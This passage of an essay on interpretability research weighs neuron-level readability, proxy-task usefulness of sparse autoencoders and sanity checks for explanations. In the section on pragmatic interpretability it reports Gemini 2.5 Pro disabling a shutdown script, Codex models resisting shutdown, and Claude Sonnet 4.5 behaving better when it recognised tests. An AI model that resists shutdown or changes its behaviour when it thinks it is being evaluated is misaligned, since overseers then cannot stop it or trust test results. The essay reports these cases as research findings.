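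He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This may well be how the neuron developed, but it is much less useful than the V shape for predicting what the neuron will do. Nobody who knew only that it detects "iy" would expect it to fire on "do it yourself". A researcher who allows enough such steps can connect almost any two concepts, so the number of neurons with "one" meaning depends heavily on how many steps she allows.

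### What the percentages count

News reports about the essay used three figures. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his essay gives a preliminary estimate of roughly 90%.

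| Count | Unit | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | An automatic explanation that predicts the activations well enough | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The sample of 500 is large enough, since chance alone would rarely move a figure of 70% by more than four percentage points. The change in criterion is a more serious problem. The 1.7% figure, which Cammarata says came from the 2023 project's most generous measure, covers neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict from its own explanations with a correlation above 0.7. The newer counts cover neurons that have one main job, and a neuron can meet that criterion without meeting the old one.

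Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that in a text of ten words its activation is 8 on "Titanic", 5 on each of four words about other ships, and 0 on the other five. Its main function is obvious, but someone who predicts its activations from the label "the *Titanic*" will expect activity on only one word. Her predictions will have a correlation of 0.59 with the real activations, so the 2023 project would not have counted this neuron.

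The Qwen figure also uses a different unit, the pole, which is one side of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and the failures are spread at random across poles, 81% of neurons have a single main job on each side, and some of those neurons have two different jobs.

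So the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *I Can See Everything*. The two GPT-2 XL counts are closer to a fair comparison because the model is the same. Some of the improvement is surely real, since Cammarata had far better AI tools in 2026 than in 2023. To find out how much they helped, someone could score the new descriptions of the 500 neurons by the old method.

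Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as one thing. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but says he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. He also says that when he looked closely at jobs that seemed unrelated, the fault was usually in the tool. For example, the *Titanic* neuron often fired because the word "boat" was about to come next, but the tool had looked only at the preceding words.

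Other researchers disagreed widely about the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. That figure is hard to assess without knowing what he was counting, but it need not contradict Cammarata's 90%. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be able to explain almost nothing the model does with them.

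### Whether readable neurons add up to a readable network

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised two objections. One is about how the essay counts neurons with a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines such neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

His other objection, reported by the Hindustan Times, is that making sense of some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. This would apply even if every label were correct. In one deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more larger combinations. Most of these combinations surely do nothing of interest, but researchers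 can't tell which ones matter from a list of what each neuron does alone.

Cammarata's essay contains a partial answer. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each part you fill in limits what the neighbouring parts can be, and suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. He gives the example of a researcher who searches directly for a "deception" feature. She may miss the smaller mechanisms that produce deceptive behaviour, because she would need to know the surrounding network to recognise them. This is a good argument for studying whole networks. But a crossword solver can see which squares are still empty, whereas a researcher who can count a network's unlabelled neurons has no comparable way to count the combinations of neurons she has overlooked.

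On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every word, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This makes the model's response to a given word easier to explain, since only a small share of the neurons matters much. It doesn't mean researchers can ignore 92.2% of the neurons, because different neurons are strongly active on different words. And because the 2.9% increase is an average, rare behaviour could have disappeared without raising it much.

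Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even the description "American places" would exclude most random text for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its real activations with ones simulated from its description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair. The test covered only the neuron's strong activations. How adequate the descriptions appear therefore depends on the test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

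Some support came from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output, while most earlier work had examined what makes them fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". The mixture looks arbitrary only if the neuron's effect on the output is ignored. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read neurons, but it is yet another kind of count, and it leaves out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

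Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them, but she would have to interpret a lot of them.

The number of neurons to explain also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of silencing weak neurons on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and allowed each the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons on each word as the smallest, although they were a smaller share of its total (21.5%, compared with 37.9%). A researcher who wanted to account for everything that mattered to a single word would have to explain all of those neurons.

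## Third view: success is usefulness on tasks outside interpretability

Supporters of the third view judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task that people outside the field would recognise, such as detecting harmful requests or getting a model to behave the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. If someone labelled every neuron in a large model but couldn't do anything with the labels, they would have reason to doubt that she understood the model.

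### The case for judging by use

Interpretability researchers who evaluate their own methods usually choose the metrics too. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that someone has labelled "harmful request". The label may predict the feature's activations well, and silencing the feature may have the expected effect on other features, yet the feature may still fail to activate on half of the harmful requests that people send. Testing it on real requests would reveal this and allow a fair comparison with methods that don't use features, which might perform better.

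Such tasks would give interpretability much of what the common task gave machine translation. A team can't win such a contest with only a copy of the network. If a chatbot behaves better whenever it detects a test, the copy will too, and the team still has to find a way to stop that behavior.

The third view also addresses the concern about how much of a network remains unexplained. A particular task doesn't require a complete account of the network, and attempting the task shows whether a partial account is good enough.

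### A distant goal, a task for today and the simplest method

The best-known version of this view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In it, Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced in December 2025 that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed by their own progress and other people's. They mainly want artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) to turn out well, and they now choose projects that they think would help.

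Researchers who hold this view can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so they begin with what they call a North Star, a meaningful step towards their ultimate aim, such as stopping future models from acting differently under test. Then they look for a proxy task, an objective task they can attempt on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. In this case, they could take a current model that behaves differently when it detects a test and try to remove the difference.

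To check whether a proxy task is good, researchers imagine succeeding at it. If success wouldn't really convince them that they were closer to the North Star, they need another task.

They also try the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and develop new methods only when those fail. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to resist. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

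The explanation predicted this result, which gives it some support, but it may not apply to other models. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The Google DeepMind team argues that a task can test understanding directly, in reply to a common worry that proxy tasks are too narrow to measure it. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, then deleting that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests, and anyone can check whether it does. In another task, auditors have to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

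A project the team supervised shows how this can work when nobody has chosen the task in advance. Two researchers compared a model trained to reason with the model it had started from. The two models differed mainly at the beginning of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. So they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. Together, the models recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests the guess was at least roughly right.

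This view is close to the first, but the team also requires the result to concern something other than interpretability's own concepts. They consider a feature with a causal effect and a label suggesting "awareness of tests" to be weak evidence. It is better evidence if steering with a direction built from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. They would also judge attempts at a complete account of a network by what people can do with the account, not by how little it leaves unexplained.

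### Actionability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, proposes a broader standard. Research is actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers say what to do. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" is barely concrete, while exact instructions with implementation details are very concrete. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps with something besides interpretability.

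A finding's position on the two dimensions can change after publication. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a kind of lookup memory. They recommended no specific action, so the work was low on both dimensions. Other researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing what a model has learned without retraining it, and those methods rank high on both. Judging the original paper by its immediate uses would have undervalued it.

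Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in what people know. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This case suits the third view especially well because people learned something useful from a network.

It is often hard to tell whether people would have made the same decision without the explanation. A hospital that stops using a model after reading an explanation of its errors might have stopped because of the errors alone. Orgad and colleagues recommend comparing methods that change a model's behaviour against ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training. If an engineer could have got the same improvement by rewriting a prompt, the insight added little.

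The two dimensions don't measure how much an outcome matters. A precise, thoroughly tested repair for a trivial fault ranks high on both. Nanda's team would reject that project because it has no worthwhile North Star, though people with different priorities may disagree about which projects have one.

### What the autoencoder scores measured

The main evidence for the third view comes from sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation in a model readable. Researchers had no ground truth to check the features against, so they compared autoencoders mainly by how accurately each one rebuilt the activations at a given sparsity, meaning the average number of features active at once.

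One common measure of accuracy is loss recovered. Researchers replace a model's activations at one place with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ its loss when those activations are all zero, the score is

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 10.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2. The autoencoder then recovers 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. A better design that lowers the loss to 2.1 recovers 98.75%.

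Perfect reconstruction from a few readable features would have been a major success, but nobody expected it, and it was unclear what researchers could do with a 98.75% reconstruction that they couldn't do with a 97.5% one. The missing part might be noise, but it might also contain the concepts people most want to find. At least some of it was not noise, because larger autoencoders had new features that captured concepts previously left in the error.

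An autoencoder could score perfectly on reconstruction and sparsity and still be worthless. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time. It would have a separate feature for every possible activation, like a lookup table.

The pressure to use few features can also distort them. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both for a pig. It can activate just one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". Someone who reads the label "mammal" will not expect the exception. This is called feature absorption, and ordinary reconstruction scores don't reveal it.

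In artificial data, researchers can choose the true features and count how many an autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports such an experiment with four modern designs. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may differ from this artificial data, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't imply that the autoencoder has found the true features.

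### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to find out whether autoencoders were useful, so they chose a task on which they expected autoencoders to do well. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request that were not in the detector's training examples. They reasoned that a detector built from a few clean concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in those examples.

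They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, using activations from a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, and the final test used jailbreaks absent from training. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating that text in capitals. The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations and has been a standard tool for years.

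The probe ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

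The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The second drop, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means ranking one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction error evidently contained information needed for detection.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the features did worse. The autoencoder may have missed some important concepts, or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of features for it. So the result is good evidence that these autoencoders don't help with this task, but weaker evidence that their features are wrong.

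Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested the same hope more widely in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using conditions where probes tend to perform poorly, such as few examples, many wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders did better than simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve results.

In their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they wanted autoencoders to beat the baseline and kept finding promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time they worked hard to improve the baseline. If they had stopped at the first promising result, they would have reported a success.

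### Steering and removing knowledge

Autoencoders also seemed suited to steering, since a researcher can turn up a feature and see whether the model talks more about that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of getting a model to bring a concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts, taken from existing labels of autoencoder features, at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models.

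Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which for scores $c$, $i$ and $f$ is

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

and counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that rambles about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user wanted a recipe gets 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so it scores nothing overall.

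Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by further training. Autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, a very simple steering method that averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. Difference-in-means was also among the best methods for detecting a concept, and autoencoders were uncompetitive there too.

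Difference-in-means had labelled examples, while an autoencoder learns its features without any. That difference matters little to someone who already knows which concept she wants, because the labelled examples were easy to get. Wu and colleagues had a language model write them for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

A more recent study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is more favorable to the features. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the automatic labels were responsible for the earlier poor results. They instead matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a low-compute form of further training,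 but prompting still did better.

This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders, because it covers features selected for matching a tag well, while a user may want a concept for which no such feature exists. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too, but it wasn't tested on the same concepts. Still, most of the gap between features and prompting had closed on one measure, whether the concept appeared in the answer. So AxBench's negative result was probably due partly to the labels, and the features control the model's output better than it suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model. They consider it more useful to researchers checking what a feature means than in a product.

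The evidence on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, is also mixed. Researchers find features that are active on dangerous biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, then set them to negative values whenever they activate. Ideally, the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology and stays as good at everything else. Smith and colleagues cite an early study of this method by Farrell and colleagues as another negative result. But *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) cites later papers that claim in their titles that autoencoders work for unlearning or can improve it.

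### What changed when researchers used more than one score

SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen and colleagues built, applies eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The goal of one test is to get a model to answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. An autoencoder with separate features for country and language should make this possible.

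An autoencoder design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional measures, reconstruction and sparsity, but much better at separating concepts, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. Researchers who relied on the traditional measures would have rejected it. The outside tasks, or at least tasks further outside than reconstruction, changed which method looked best, and the third view's supporters say this is their purpose. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods without autoencoders still beat autoencoders on several of the tests.

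Equal scores on such tests don't show that two autoencoders have found the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. One autoencoder scored 0.797 on a probing test after a tenth of the usual training data, compared with 0.805 after the full amount. The paper warns that autoencoders that behave alike don't necessarily have reproducible features. This matters to anyone who wants to know which concepts the model uses, though not to someone who only wants a probe.

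### Where autoencoders helped

Autoencoders did better at finding things that nobody was looking for. When Smith and colleagues examined the features that best separated their harmful requests from the harmless ones, one of the top features seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so the autoencoders had helped the linear probe win. Smith and colleagues think they might never have noticed the problem with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and Engels used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets.

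Another project found features that were active when a model could recall facts about a named person or thing. Steering with these features made the model make up answers about unfamiliar names, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had been using autoencoders to study made-up answers but hadn't set out to find such a signal.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simple methods beat them when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. His team had by then made autoencoders a lower priority without abandoning them. The team thinks it could not have confidently reached this conclusion about their usefulness by improving reconstruction scores, and says it learned little about whether they were useful in its first six months of trying to improve those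 scores.

I think this is the strongest point in favour of proxy tasks.

 The reconstruction scores kept improving throughout that period, and the outside tasks were what showed how little the improvement was worth.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's favourite example of useful work involves much simpler tools. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

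Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took two prompts, one suggesting that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the activations on the second prompt from those on the first to get a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than the direction from this single pair of prompts.

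An auditor who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model was safe. The steering result was a reason to doubt that conclusion, and getting it did not require knowing how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests or which of its parts are involved.

The 8% is harder to interpret. Lindsey's team found that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so the result depends on which direction a researcher subtracts. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause misbehaviour that would not occur in real use. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. One check would be to subtract the direction in situations the model already takes to be real, which should make little difference if the direction only affects awareness of tests.

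### Objections and replies

Researchers may get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models that write something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie from a more careful model. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that results on the task could improve without progress towards the North Star, and to change the task when they find one. But nobody can measure progress towards the North Star directly, so this depends on the researchers' judgement about future models.

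A reader of the team's post raised a case where that judgement matters. Researchers can sometimes extract a model's secret by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This works well today, but more capable models will probably notice the trick. The reader suggested training a current model to recognise it and seeing which methods still work. Nanda liked using artificial models to test narrow predictions like this one, but thought discoveries from open-ended work on them might not apply to real models.

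A method can also succeed for reasons that nobody knows. Someone could discover by trial and error that silencing neuron 3 repairs the adding network, without knowing what the neuron does. The designers might then add a warning light that uses neuron 3 to detect sums over 180. A person who understood the network would know that the repair disables the light, but the person who found the repair by trial and error would not.

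Supporters can reply that she could retest the repair after every change. That's reasonable when tests are easy to run and failures are obvious. Retesting is less reassuring when the model recognises tests, and Gao's argument for knowing why a safety method works applies in that case. A successful result is therefore better evidence of understanding if the researcher predicted it from her explanation and can say when the method should fail.

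The last objection is that task scores will crowd out explanation. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh distinguishes between learning something real about a model and improving a chosen result. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and if researchers who do it have to beat methods that skip it, the projects that survive will be those that improved the result, whether or not anyone learned anything.

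His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to put activations into words. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. Auditors might find such a tool useful, but even a fluent description doesn't explain the mechanism.

Nanda's team has a partial reply. It requires new methods to beat simple baselines, but a project that aims to explain something can succeed without doing so if it makes a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right, as the project on backtracking did.

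However, the team thinks that most insights into today's models won't be directly useful for safety, and that work on these models matters mainly because it shows which methods are reliable. It says that finding features for familiar names was more important as evidence that autoencoders can find unexpected things than for what it revealed about made-up answers. Someone who wanted to know why models make things up would probably rank these in the opposite order.

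## Whether researchers can tell understanding from the impression of it

A fluent description of how a network works can persuade people even if it is false. This matters for all four views, because their supporters must at some point decide whether to believe an explanation. To find out how far to trust those decisions, researchers can try the same methods on a system whose workings they already know, or on a network that has learned nothing, where any finding about what it learned must be a mistake.

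### A microprocessor that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of them. They simulated ten seconds each of the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the chip's activity with standard methods from neuroscience.

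Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). The part that adds is built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead them towards a description like this.

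In one experiment, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who stopped at these results might conclude that some are. Each transistor helps with a simple job, such as adding, and the experiment mostly shows which jobs each game needed while it was starting up.

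Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular sights. They found a few that depended on it strongly, but they knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. They think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

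Other methods gave a mix of correct and misleading results. Averaging activity over regions of the chip revealed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another, which neuroscientists often take as a sign of influence. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

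Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording had also picked the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, so the patterns looked readable partly because of that choice.

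Many of the individual findings were true, but together they did not explain the microprocessor as an engineer would. Jonas and Kording could see this only because they already knew how it worked. If they had been studying a brain, they might have taken similar results for progress.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and a trained network differs from both. They thought their experiments would have meant more if they had controlled the code the chip was running, so that it did one kind of operation at a time. Interpretability researchers have one clear advantage here, because they can do something similar by choosing a language model's prompts, as they do with the sentences about Mary and John. But Jonas and Kording also thought it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders, because they could have searched for one. Nobody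 has a comparable list of the parts a language model should contain.

### Maps that stay the same when the network changes

Researchers have often explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worried that people were judging these maps by how sensible they looked, so they devised two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

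Any map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Simple gradient maps, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the network's answer, did change. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a neural network. A person who sees a bird's outline in such a map may easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

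Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, and their results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Take four pixels from a picture of a white digit on a black background:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
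| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The two maps differ on whether each white pixel counted for or against the answer. But both are zero wherever the picture is black, so anyone who ignores the signs will see the same digit twice. Adebayo and colleagues saw this on real images. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the maps stayed similar if they ignored the signs, and a bird's shape was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network.

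According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results of these tests depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. In an ordinary photograph with one obvious object, a trained network and a random one may give similar maps because there is little else to highlight. So a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still be useful on other images.

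Passing the weight test shows that the maps depend on the model's weights, but not that they are correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a faulty program that read the weights in the wrong order would also pass, and its maps would be wrong.

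### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and versions of those models with random weights.

The researchers drew 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write a label for each. To score a label, they showed a language model passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge, from the label, whether the feature was active on those words. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially among the larger models. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too.

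Another control showed that the scoring had some value. Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced its representation of each incoming word with new random numbers every time the word appeared. The labels then scored little better than chance. A random network, by contrast, usually receives the same numbers whenever the word "blue" appears. It can turn them into activations consistent enough for an autoencoder to pick out. The label "the word blue" then correctly describes the activations, even though training did not create the feature.

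To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word $t$, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature has an entropy of 0 if it is active only on "blue", and 2 if it is equally active on "blue", "navy", "azure" and "cobalt". In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later features stood for more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise like this. But high entropy alone is weak evidence of abstraction, because entropy was also high in the control with fresh random numbers, where a feature had no consistent word to respond to.

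These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the autoencoders. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores differed between a trained single-layer network and a random one, and the smallest Pythia models also showed a gap. In a study of chess games that Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. So autoencoders can find things that a network has learned, but a researcher can't tell from a high average score alone whether hers have done so. To find out, she would need to repeat the test on a random version of the network.

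### Why people overrate their grasp of mechanisms

A researcher who reads a list of features also has to judge how well she understands the network, and people are often bad at judging their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than before.

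Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. A later estimate of its size from their data is about half a standard deviation, which is substantial but leaves plenty of variation between people. Participants were more overconfident about mechanisms than about national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Expertise may not protect researchers from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their degree subject, but not how well they could explain everyday things such as WiFi. Interpretability researchers might therefore be most overconfident about the networks they work on.

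A person can lower her rating of her own understanding without finding a specific gap in it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. So asking a researcher to write out her explanation may make her more modest without showing her which part is wrong.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. This confusion is one possible source of the illusion of understanding, and it is especially relevant to people who judge interpretability by its uses. Someone who has made a model more honest by steering it has learned which intervention works, but she might easily feel that she has also learned how honesty works in the model.

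The philosopher J. D. Trout draws on findings like these in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) to argue that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, though people use it to decide which explanations to accept. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Hindsight bias is a particular danger when people label features. Once someone has read the label "legal language", the passages that activate the feature may seem to fit it obviously, even if she might never have predicted which passages would do so.

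De Regt objected that Trout's argument left understanding with no role in science, and Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that de Regt had misread him. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that both philosophers identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. Their dispute therefore matters less for testing than it may seem. Neither would accept a researcher's feeling of insight as a research result.

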